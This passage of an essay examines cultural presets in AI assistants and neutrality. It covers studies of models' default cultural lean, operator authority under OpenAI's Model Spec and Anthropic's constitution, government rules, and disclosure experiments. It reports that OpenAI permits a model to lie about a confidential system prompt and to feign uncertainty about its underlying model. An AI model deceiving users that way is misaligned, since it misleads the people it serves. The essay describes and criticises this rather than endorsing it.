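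Average scores can hide such changes, so testers should compare the two answers to each question. Suppose that out of 1,000 factual questions, the model gets 30 right only with no setting and 10 right only under setting A. Its accuracy falls by only two points, although 40 answers have changed. If the setting had no real effect, the changes should split about evenly, and the two groups would typically differ by about √40, or 6. A difference of 20 is more than three times that, so the setting is very probably doing harm. If the testers had used a different 1,000 questions for each setting, a two-point fall could easily have been luck.

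Quality of help is harder to score. Reviewers can read pairs of answers without knowing which setting produced them, and judge whether both are correct and complete and whether the model was equally willing to help in each. Some test questions should also include irrelevant cultural cues. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, could make models' answers much more local. A user who mentions A's currency while asking about a medicine should get the same dose as one who doesn't.

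The most important comparison for neutrality is between settings A and B. Dang and colleagues averaged their scores over four countries, so their table can't show whether Vietnamese users would get worse answers than Danish ones. If setting A lowers accuracy by five points and setting B doesn't lower it at all, the operator is not helping the two countries equally, even if both presets describe local customs perfectly.

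## Testing the model with no preset selected

An operator who distrusts both presets can select neither, but can't assume that the assistant will then stay out of cultural questions. A language model has no counterpart to CLDR's root file, which its editors try to keep free of any particular country's conventions, so a reviewer has to test "none" as carefully as A and B.

### Which country the default resembles

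Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, tested how models answer when the prompt names no country. Their 24 prompts asked for things like a story about a boy and his kite, an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old and a recipe for "a local dish". They worked out which country each answer resembled in five steps:

1. They gathered 4,334 statements about customs in 22 countries, some from an existing dataset and some written by GPT-4.1.
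2. They ran each statement through the model and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. Many features match a recognizable subject, such as tea or olive oil.
3. They kept the features that revealed most about which country a statement concerned, and averaged them into a profile for each country.
4. They subtracted the average of all the profiles, which left what was distinctive about each country. They did the same with the features of each new answer.
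5. They matched each answer to the country with the highest cosine similarity, a measure from −1 to 1 of how far two lists of numbers point the same way.

They illustrate the last two steps with three invented features, for rice, baseball and tea. "A warm cup of tea" scores (0, 0, 8). Subtracting the average profile, (1.56, 1.44, 2.22), leaves (−1.56, −1.44, 5.78). The British profile is (−1.56, −1.44, 2.78). The phrase's similarity is 0.96 to Britain, −0.28 to Japan and −0.60 to the United States, so it counts as British.

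With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, 33.1% of the answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. Equal shares would have given each country 4.5%. The two countries' combined 60% is more than the list's tilt towards English-speaking places would explain. Seven of the 22 entries are English-speaking (England and Scotland appear alongside the UK), and equal shares would have given all seven together 32%.

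The method assigns every answer to its nearest country, however faint the resemblance, and has no label for "nowhere in particular". It must assign a country even to a poem about a lonely lighthouse, another of the prompts. The 60% of answers counted as American or British may therefore include some that weren't noticeably either.

Khanuja and colleagues then steered the model towards each of the 22 countries by adding a direction to its activations. They measured the imbalance with an index that is 0 when every country has an equal share. The index was 0.333 when the prompt named no country and 0.115 when it named one. Steering lowered it to 0.051 or 0.045, depending on whether the prompt also named the country. At 0.045, the US share was 13.1% and the UK share was 10.7%.

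The steered figures don't show that steering cures the default, because they pool answers aimed at all 22 countries. If steering worked perfectly, the shares would be equal simply because the researchers had aimed the same number of answers at each country, and each answer would still reflect one country's culture, such as Thailand's, Greece's or Turkey's. The index measures a symmetry that defenders of adaptive neutrality cite but no individual user sees. A user who names no country and receives no steering still gets the lopsided default.

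### Metaphors for time, death and family

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) compared the default with particular countries more directly. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts. For each concept, they collected 20 metaphors for each of five countries and 20 with no country named. All 600 were in English. They turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists in each group, and tested whether the default average was significantly closer to the American average or to another country's.

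| Concept | Default closer to the US than to | Default closer than the US to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | None |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | None |
| Success | None | Japan |
| Family | None | None |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

Six of the 20 comparisons favoured the United States, two favoured another country and 12 showed no significant difference. The two that favoured another country are weak evidence, since both passed only the 5% threshold, which one or two comparisons in 20 might pass by chance. The results for time and death were much stronger.

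So on some subjects, responses to the unmarked prompt are not midway between the countries. This disproves a general claim that "none" is neutral, but it doesn't show that the default is American on every subject. The 12 inconclusive comparisons don't show that it is neutral elsewhere either, because 20 metaphors may be too few to detect a small lean. The result for family also gives a father in A little reassurance, since a model could use balanced metaphors about families and still favour the daughter's independence.

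Part of the distance may come from how the model treats the other countries. In 17 of its 20 Indian metaphors for death, a clay pot shatters and the air inside rejoins the sky. A default answer can be very different from that without being American. Telling a model that it is in India seems to add a great deal to its answer, while telling it that it is in the United States adds little. Linguists call this kind of asymmetry markedness, where one category goes without saying and the others need a signal. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies the idea to cultures, treating a prompt with no country as the unmarked case.

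Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found a similar pattern in four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated the acceptability of 150 everyday acts, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations, first with no society named and then for each of 90 societies. In three models, the default ratings, given with no society named, were closest to the ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the default ratings with what people in each society had said, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th. The default therefore matches the models' portrayal of Americans better than it matches Americans' own answers, and may serve Americans poorly too.

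### The default is a mixture

No single country explains everything the default does. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models questions with no clue to where the user lived. When asked to guess the country, the models often declined, but their most common guess was the United States. They mostly gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans don't generally use. An operator can't describe this default as "setting US", because a user who relied on that description would read a Celsius oven temperature as Fahrenheit.

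Models don't always abandon their defaults when the user gives clues about their background. After one clue, such as the name of a local shop, the models identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling a model to work out the user's background before answering closed most of that gap in the larger models.

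Values are mixed too. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and found that the answers persistently leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They also found that a "no perspective" condition is hard to test. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", giving the reason that an AI doesn't need leisure. Because the models kept switching between answering as a person and as a machine, the researchers left this condition out of their main analysis and told the models to answer as "a human" instead. A reviewer of the assistant can avoid this problem by asking for advice, as the father does, rather than for the model's own feelings.

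The mixture suits some users better than others. *The Culture Within* (2026) concludes that models treat Anglophone norms as the default, so people elsewhere have to supply context that English-speaking users can leave out. The disadvantage was 22 to 26 percentage points when three models wrote freely, but at most about 11 when they picked from a list of options. A multiple-choice test with no preset selected could therefore miss most of the lean that users encounter in conversation.

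Law should be tested separately. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) leaves the country out of a question and checks which country's legal and administrative system the model assumes. If the father asks whether his daughter legally needs his consent but doesn't name a country, and the assistant assumes B's law, it has applied part of a preset that nobody selected.

### Language as a preset nobody chose

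Even with no preset selected, a user has to write in some language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT the same psychological tests in Chinese and English, then repeated them with ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. In Chinese, the models gave more weight to relationships and to the circumstances behind someone's behaviour. MIT Sloan's press release about the work, *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), reports that the models were more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about the family's future when asked in Chinese, and one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English.

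The release also mentions countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English but have more group-minded values than most writers of English training text. In country A, a father might write to the assistant in A's language while his daughter writes in English. They could get different advice about the same wedding, even though neither has selected a preset.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight models with many more questions per task and found no consistent effect of language. GPT was sensitive to language in two tasks and ERNIE in one, while Gemini, Claude and Grok showed no significant effect in the main tests. The study was not an exact replication, because Lu and colleagues hadn't released their questions. In one task, Sun and Wang also told the models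 to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which would tend to hide a difference between the languages. The two papers suggest that language matters for some models and tasks, so an operator has to test its own model on its own tasks.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn separated language from explicit instructions on a larger scale. Changing the language moved the models' answers about as much as telling them to answer as, say, a Turkish person, but it was much less likely to move them in the right direction. Their results for individualism show the difference. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked the countries exactly as the human data do:

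| Prompt | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.36 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | 0.59 |
| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.78 |

On some of the most contested questions, the language used had little effect on the models' answers. People's views on whether homosexuality is justifiable vary widely between countries, with a coefficient of variation (the spread divided by the average) of 0.59. The models' answers varied much less between languages, with a coefficient of 0.10, because they nearly always called homosexuality justifiable.

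Language was the weaker signal in other studies too. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), switching from English to Chinese cut six models' combined distance from China's survey scores by 15%, while telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person cut it by 30%. Two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and both stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that using the user's own language made Claude's advice more group-minded and Gemini's more individualist. Language also can't distinguish countries that share one. Eriksson and colleagues used a survey in which Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models they tested reproduced the difference between the two societies, in Arabic or in English.

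Wedgwood and colleagues also found that changing only the language of the prompt shifted answers without bringing them much closer to local opinion. Using language as a preset therefore breaks uniform neutrality, and it often fails to achieve reflective neutrality because the answers don't move towards the views of the people who speak the language.

A reviewer can separate the effect of language from the effect of the setting by asking each question in English and in A's language, with and without setting A. Suppose the assistant rates the importance of parental consent at 4 in English with no setting, 5 in A's language with no setting, and 7 in both languages under setting A. Changing the language alone then raises the rating by one point. The setting raises it by three points in English but only two in A's language, so testing only in English would overstate the setting's effect for most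 people in A.

### Making every language give the same answer

One response is to train the variation away. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a user who has told the model that he is British. When he asks an ambiguous question about literature, the model answers Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, so the prompt's language has overridden what he said about himself.

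Their method asks the model the same everyday question in eight languages and takes the most common answer as the consensus, provided that at least two languages agree and there is no tie. It then trains the model to prefer that answer in all eight. They measured agreement between languages with a version of Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of language pairs that give the same answer and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. An unusable answer counts as disagreeing with all the others. Training raised κ from 0.309 to 0.405 in a Qwen model, from 0.409 to 0.484 in a Llama model and from 0.581 to 0.658 in a Gemma model.

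This is uniform neutrality applied to languages, and it has the same weakness. Resck and colleagues point out that a model could give a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language and be perfectly consistent. Suppose the model tells the father "the decision is hers" in five languages and "ask her to wait" in three. Consensus training would push all eight towards the majority answer, "the decision is hers". The test score would improve, but speakers of the other three languages would lose the answer closest to their own customs. The eight answers also aren't independent if the same English-heavy training has influenced them all.

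In the experiment, one culture's answers barely spread. The consensus answers leaned further towards the United States than the original models did, by up to 4.1 percentage points, but after training no country's share of the answers had moved by more than 1.2 points. The clearer drawback was in the Llama model, which followed the user's stated nationality 43.1% of the time instead of 49.9% and correctly answered fewer questions about everyday life in different countries. A softer version of the method reversed most of both declines.

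Whether answering consistently across languages is neutral depends on what the user has said. If he has told the assistant that he is British, consistency removes a preset he never chose. If he has said nothing, his language may be the best available clue to what he means, and removing its influence gives him the answer favoured in most of the other languages. Resck and colleagues sensibly recommend the training only where a stated identity settles which culture applies. But they derive their consensus from questions that mention no country, where a single answer is hardest to defend.

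Disputed facts are different, since users on both sides of the border should get the same account anyway. That account should come from checked sources, because the model's own answers can share a mistake that a vote among them would not correct.

### What follows from a default that leans

These findings give defenders of presets a good argument:

1. With no preset, the assistant leans towards some cultures on some questions.
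2. An operator who refuses to offer presets leaves that lean in place.
3. Therefore, refusing to offer presets is not neutral between the users those cultures suit and the users they don't.

The argument works if neutrality means equal help, and it supports the earlier point that inaction can favour the stronger side. It applies only where the default leans, and the operator has to establish that for each subject.

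People can still object to a preset for taking sides, even though no option is neutral. In the same way, they can object to a map that puts a town in the wrong country, even though every flat map of the world distorts something.

A preset can also represent people's views less accurately than the default it replaces. Suppose people in A rate the importance of parental consent at 7 out of 10 on average, and the assistant's default is 5. A preset that moves the assistant to 6 narrows the gap from 2 points to 1, but one that moves it to 10 widens the gap to 3. A critic can accept the first preset and object to the second without claiming that the default is neutral.

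A default that leans one way on one subject also doesn't justify a setting on another. If the default favours country B's view of marriage, the operator has a reason to explain country A's view properly, but not to tell users in A that the border region is theirs. The minimum standard also applies whichever way the default leans.

Operators can also change the default. Users in A now have to explain themselves to the assistant more often than English-speaking users do. If the assistant asked everyone which country's law applied or which customs mattered to them, the burden would be more equal, and the assistant would need to guess less from their language. Questions alone won't settle what it should say about the daughter, but they would remove some of the lean without a national preset.

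An operator who defends a preset as a correction has to keep checking what it corrects, because defaults change between models. In Luther and Brown's tests, GPT-4, prompted in English with no country named, was closer to China (a total distance of 128) than to the United States (192). GPT-5 was close to the United States (77). A setting tuned to offset one model's lean could push users of the next model too far the other way if it is left unchanged.

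## Deciding who may set, see and override the preset

Someone must have the authority to correct a preset whenever the model changes. The father might want a say too, since he gets the advice, but he can switch setting A off only if he knows about it and the rules allow it. The companies that train the models write most of those rules. Governments have started to add their own, and some governments want the answers to reflect particular values.

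### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document about how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, every instruction has one of five levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two instructions conflict:

1. **Root:** rules that nobody can override, mostly against serious harm.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products or groups of users, such as children.
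3. **Developer:** instructions from the operator.
4. **User:** requests from the user, together with defaults that an operator or user can override, but only explicitly.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that give way even to a hint. Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has overridden the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

An operator who writes setting A into a prompt does so at the developer level, so the operator's instructions take priority over the father's. If the prompt tells the model always to advise parents by A's customs, and the father asks it to leave custom aside, the model should follow the operator. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor that should keep giving hints even when a pupil orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. That makes sense in a lesson, and Estonia's school app works in much the same way, but a father asking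 about his family has better reason than the pupil to expect a direct answer.

OpenAI gives operators so much freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too heavily to do worse in an open market. That reasoning doesn't apply to pupils whose ministry chose the assistant for them.

By default, the model should tell the user about such a conflict. If an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By the same rule, the assistant would tell the father that it can advise him only by A's customs.

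### An objective default that operators can replace

One of the user-level defaults is to "assume an objective point of view". On a moral question, the model should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Questions about grave violations of human rights are an exception, so the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. With no preset, the model should therefore tell the father what the law allows and how people see the matter, not "She is an adult and may choose".

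Because this is a user-level default, an operator can replace it. In OpenAI's example, an operator tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI says the model should answer "No" and argue that the policy fights discrimination by discriminating. The balanced reply that would have been correct without the instruction now counts as a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction but allows this anyway, adding that some kinds of intentional deception break its separate usage policies.

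An operator who can have the model oppose affirmative action in its own voice can presumably also have it favour parental consent that way. The listener would then get the same bare verdict that caused trouble earlier, without knowing that it came from a preset.

However, in a root-level section on people's ties to one another, OpenAI considers a user who asks whether to break up with a partner. The model should reply that only the user can decide, and then help the user think it through. Read strictly, this would stop any operator from having the assistant tell the father to make his daughter wait. But the section is mainly about users who treat a model as a companion, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it applies to an operator's cultural instructions.

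The objective default also contains some cultural judgments. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI wants the model to say "Absolutely" and counts a reply that dwells on the nation's faults as a violation. "Absolutely" is a kind answer to someone who wants reassurance, but if the holiday in A celebrates the capture of the disputed region, giving it means taking a side.

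The instructions about balance raise a similar difficulty. The model should give each view attention in proportion to its evidence and its "level of acceptance", but that level depends on whose views are counted. Waiting for consent has 62% support in A and might have 10% in B. If a model gives this view more attention in A, it could be following the default or departing from it, depending on whether acceptance is measured in A or worldwide.

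### Stricter promises for ChatGPT

Some of OpenAI's promises cover every deployment. For instance, the company won't let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". Others cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. In those products, localization shouldn't override any principle above the guideline level, which protects the objective point of view.

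OpenAI based the promise about tone and facts in its February 2026 announcement on this principle. The promise covers the "balance" of facts as well as their substance. If ChatGPT is legally required to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything added. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published in March, restates the company's commitment never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in such products.

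The four questions show how much depends on whose product the father is using:

| Question | ChatGPT, localized for A | An operator's own product for A |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May read the day first | May read the day first |
| Gift | May follow A's office customs | May follow A's office customs |
| Region | Should describe both claims, unless A's law prevents it | May argue for A's claim alone if the operator says so |
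| Daughter | May explain A's customs, but shouldn't take a side | May say "Ask her to wait" if the operator says so, on the more permissive reading |

In its February announcement, OpenAI promises both to reflect "cultural norms and values" and to leave the substance of the facts alone. Localization also isn't supposed to override the objective default, which covers moral questions as well as factual ones. ChatGPT therefore couldn't give fathers in A and B opposite advice on the grounds that values aren't facts, even if it told them the same things about the law. The consistent reading is that ChatGPT may draw on A's values when it explains what people in A expect, and on A's manners when it chooses its words, but shouldn't take a side on the marriage. This would be a good rule, but a government that has heard OpenAI offer to reflect its country's values may expect something else.

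### Gaps in the promises

The consumer promises may not cover a version made for a government. OpenAI encourages operators, and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to follow them but doesn't require it. Estonia's student app is part of ChatGPT Edu, the product for educational institutions, and the version reportedly planned for the UAE's government would also be for an institution, so neither looks like a direct consumer product. OpenAI says people can always use the ordinary ChatGPT instead. That helps an adult in Abu Dhabi if the global version stays available, but it is less useful to a pupil who has to do schoolwork in the ministry's app.

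The promises that cover all deployments would still apply. The promise about civic processes would rule out a preset that discouraged people from voting, but it might not rule out one that always described the monarchy favorably.

Even for ChatGPT, the promise about localization protects only principles above the guideline level, and the principle that no topic is off limits is a guideline. OpenAI argues in that guideline that refusing to discuss a polarizing event, such as the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square, is a form of agenda. Yet read literally, the promise would allow a localized ChatGPT to decline to discuss such an event.

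Other principles cover part of this gap. The user-level rule against lying also forbids deliberately withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding. An answer about the border region that left out B's treaty without saying so would break that rule, though an open refusal to discuss the region might not. OpenAI could close the rest of the gap by moving the principle up one level.

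The exemption for law is larger. The promise about localization applies "except as it relates to legal compliance", whatever the law demands and whoever passed it. A government that wants a different answer about the region can therefore pass a law instead of negotiating with OpenAI. Under the February announcement, ChatGPT would have to flag the change, but OpenAI doesn't commit to refusing to comply with a law that requires a false statement, or to withdrawing if a law forbids flagging.

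Users also can't count on finding out about an operator's instructions by asking, because the operator can mark its prompt confidential. OpenAI wants the model to refuse to reveal a confidential prompt rather than lie about it, but to lie if even a refusal would give the secret away. OpenAI expects this to come up very rarely, mostly when somebody is trying to trick the model. In a separate, more ordinary example, an operator has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want customers to know, so Fred should claim not to be sure when a user asks. An operator could presumably have its assistant claim the same uncertainty about whether it follows setting A.

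In its March explanation, OpenAI defends the user-level defaults by saying that only an explicit instruction can change them, which keeps any shift "transparent and legible". That's true if the father gives the instruction, but if the operator gives it in a hidden prompt, the shift is transparent to the operator and not to the father.

These rules seem to have lasted. The December 2025 edition of the Model Spec kept the same wording on localization and law, including OpenAI's statement that it doesn't require organizations to follow the consumer promises. OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, and none involve localization or objectivity.

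### How Anthropic's constitution differs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. It says that Claude should follow an operator's instruction without being given a reason, as a new employee would follow an employer's, if the instruction plausibly has a legitimate business purpose. Operators can restrict the subjects that Claude discusses, change its defaults and give it a persona with another name, but they can't turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

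Anthropic sets stricter honesty limits for operators than OpenAI does. Claude may decline to share its system prompt or to say which company's model a product uses, but it shouldn't deny being Claude. An operator could therefore keep the text of setting A private, but would have more trouble getting Claude to tell the father that no such setting exists.

On contested political and moral questions, the constitution compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, avoid loaded words and generally not volunteer opinions, though it shouldn't invent balance where the evidence is clear. Operators can adjust this default. The constitution also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the framework is clear from context, so explaining what a religious teaching means doesn't count as endorsing it. Such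 an answer resembles Raz's detached statement, and it likewise fails if the father doesn't know about setting A.

The constitution's values can be criticised as Western. A company in San Francisco wrote it, and its stress on individual autonomy and impartial officials will be more familiar in Stockholm than in many other places. Eriksson and colleagues also tested four models, including a Claude model, and found that their default ratings of everyday behaviour resembled the models' own picture of the United States. Anthropic has shown some awareness of the problem. Its 2023 constitution included principles about avoiding offence to non-Western audiences, and the 2026 one warns against flattening the world's diversity.

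The criticism is stronger against autonomy, which would push the answer about the daughter towards B, than against honesty. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even the white lie of praising a disappointing present, and OpenAI also forbids white lies by default. Plenty of people in London and Chicago would think it rude to withhold the praise. The companies' standard is stricter than ordinary manners almost anywhere, so they would have to defend it as suitable for a machine that talks to millions of people, whether or not the West shares it.

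### What US agencies may buy

The United States has rules on ideological neutrality in AI, but only for what the federal government buys. They come from an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order, language models must be neutral tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) (Federal Register, 2025). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

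For presets, the exception matters more than the rule. Suppose a federal agency buys an assistant to help families who have moved from A. If a father asks what A's customs require, he has prompted the judgment. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant favour parental consent, he hasn't prompted it, and the supplier breaks the rule. If the same instruction appears on his screen, the supplier can argue that it is readily accessible. The order therefore permits an openly partisan model. Its test is close to the one for detached statements, which also depends on what the listener knows.

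What counts as accessible is less clear. A line above the answer surely does. The order told the White House budget office to let suppliers be transparent by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, so a page in the supplier's technical documents might also count, though few fathers would find it.

The budget office issued its guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which had made an odd start for a rule about neutrality. Every supplier of a language model has to provide four things:

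- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- resources that help people use the model
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

System prompts aren't on this list, but an agency can ask for them if it thinks it needs more information. It can also ask for bias tests, such as pairs of matching political questions, for changes that a reseller made, and for any changes the supplier made to comply with a foreign government's rules. An American agency could therefore learn about a preset written for the UAE even if the people using it there did not.

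Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only as far as practicable, or before extending them. The guidance also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

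Agencies have since taken somewhat different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans suppliers from embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. They have seven days to report a material change that makes the output more biased, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

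The word "unsolicited" keeps part of the original exception, because it exempts judgments the user asked for. It doesn't clearly exempt judgments the supplier has only disclosed. Setting A could pass under the order because the father can see it, yet fail a test under the clause because he never requested it.

Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for the original principles and told them compliance was mandatory. The softer clause changes how one agency writes contracts, but the underlying policy, set out in the order and the budget office's guidance, remains in place.

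Europe has put more weight on documents for regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to report to the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to behave. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that this includes the model's principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse and the system prompt. These reports could help an official check a preset, but the father would still depend on what the operator chose to tell him.

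### What China requires

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The measures also prohibit content that undermines national unity or calls for overturning the socialist system. They make no exception for judgments that the user asks for or can see.

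A technical document from 2024 turned this into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The provider needs another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and customs, and there the model may refuse no more than 5%. The second bank stops a provider from complying by refusing everything. The model has to answer questions on some political subjects, and its answers have to be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

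China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tighter enforcement this year, driven by labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that regulators had removed over 5.6 million pieces of content in a national campaign. The targets included impersonation, false information and material harmful to children, so we can infer little about political values from the total. But the regulator also said that the main chatbots, including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, now had stricter review of training material and answers.

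Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to label text, images and video as AI-generated, but these labels don't show which values the law required the model to follow.

### Omissions and false statements

A law can require an assistant to stay silent about something or to say something, and these are very different for anyone trying to be honest. Suppose that A passes a law about the border region. What the assistant can honestly do depends on what the law demands:

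| What A's law demands | What the assistant can honestly do |
|---|---|
| Leave out B's claim | Leave it out, and tell the user that A's law prevents a full answer |
| Include A's official position | Give it as A's official position |
| Leave out B's claim and don't mention the omission | Decline to discuss who owns the region |
| Assert that B has no claim | Decline to discuss who owns the region |

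Disclosure can repair the omission, because the notice is true and directs the user to other sources, but it can't repair a false assertion in the same way. If the assistant writes "B has no claim, and A's law requires me to write this", most readers will take the second half as a withdrawal of the first, which leaves only a report of the law. A government that wanted people to believe the assertion would therefore object to the label, so a law that requires the assertion is likely to forbid labels as well.

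Kazeev and Phan's floor allows omissions but not falsehoods. That is a sound rule, though some omissions should be treated like falsehoods. "A has governed the region since 1962" may be true, but if the user asked who owns the region and the assistant leaves out the treaty that gave it to B, the sentence is almost as misleading as a false one. The notice has to appear in that answer, as OpenAI promises for ChatGPT, and not only in the terms of service.

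Disclosing an omission is honest, but it doesn't make the answer neutral. Users in B can read both claims, while users in A see one claim and a notice that something was left out. If a third of the answers about A's history carry such notices, the assistant has disclosed its omissions as promised, but its users still know much less than people across the border. An operator should count these omissions among the effects of setting A, even when the operator had no choice about them.

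If the law forbids both the notice and the refusal, the operator can't offer honest answers about the region. It could still offer a narrow product that leaves the subject out, such as one for maths homework. It should not offer a general assistant in A, which would be a real loss to people there who wanted help with medicine or their taxes.

### Whether a warning reduces the influence

This disclosure is useful mainly if it changes how people use the advice. The experiments so far are discouraging, with one partial exception.

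In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Reinecke and their colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics and divide up a public budget with the help of a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to lean left or right. People who used these moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

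Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings about bias in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and participants' views shifted towards that side. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Telling them about it before or after they wrote made no significant difference to the shift.

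Labelling the source of an argument doesn't seem to help either. Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The argument moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much opinions changed.

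The exception is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), by DiGiuseppe and Robison. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they each held. A short message warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% and made participants argue back more. Because ChatGPT was trying to correct a misconception, the warning also reduced the benefit of accurate information.

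The difference may come from the content of the warnings. Readers told only that "this assistant is biased" have no reason to feel threatened and don't know how much to correct for the bias. Adding "against people like you" at least gives them a reason to feel threatened. If this explanation is right, a notice about setting A will work unevenly. Parents among the 38% may read "follows the majority's customs" as a sign to be careful, while the other 62% may take it as a recommendation and trust the advice about their daughters more than before.

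Disclosure can also affect the adviser. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and did worse than those who heard no disclosure. An operator could likewise let setting A lean further once a notice is in place.

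None of these experiments used a cultural preset or advice about someone's family. An operator could run one that did fairly cheaply. The operator would ask parents for their view, assign them at random to setting A with a notice, setting A without a notice or no setting, and ask again after the conversation. If support for waiting rose by 10 points under setting A without a notice, by 9 with a notice and by 2 with no setting, the setting would account for 8 points of the rise, and the notice would have removed only 1 of those 8.

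Even a notice that changes nobody's mind has some value, because it lets journalists, teachers and the daughter find out what the assistant is doing. But the results are a strong reason not to treat disclosure as permission to give bare verdicts. The operator should fix the wording of the advice before adding the notice.

### A notice and controls for setting A

Who should control a setting depends on what it changes. Using the five classes of difference and the floor, a reasonable division would be:

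| What changes | Who decides | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The operator picks a starting point | Change it at any time |
| Missing context | The user; the operator may suggest a likely country | Correct it in the conversation |
| Social convention | The operator, with local reviewers | Turn it off, or pick another country's |
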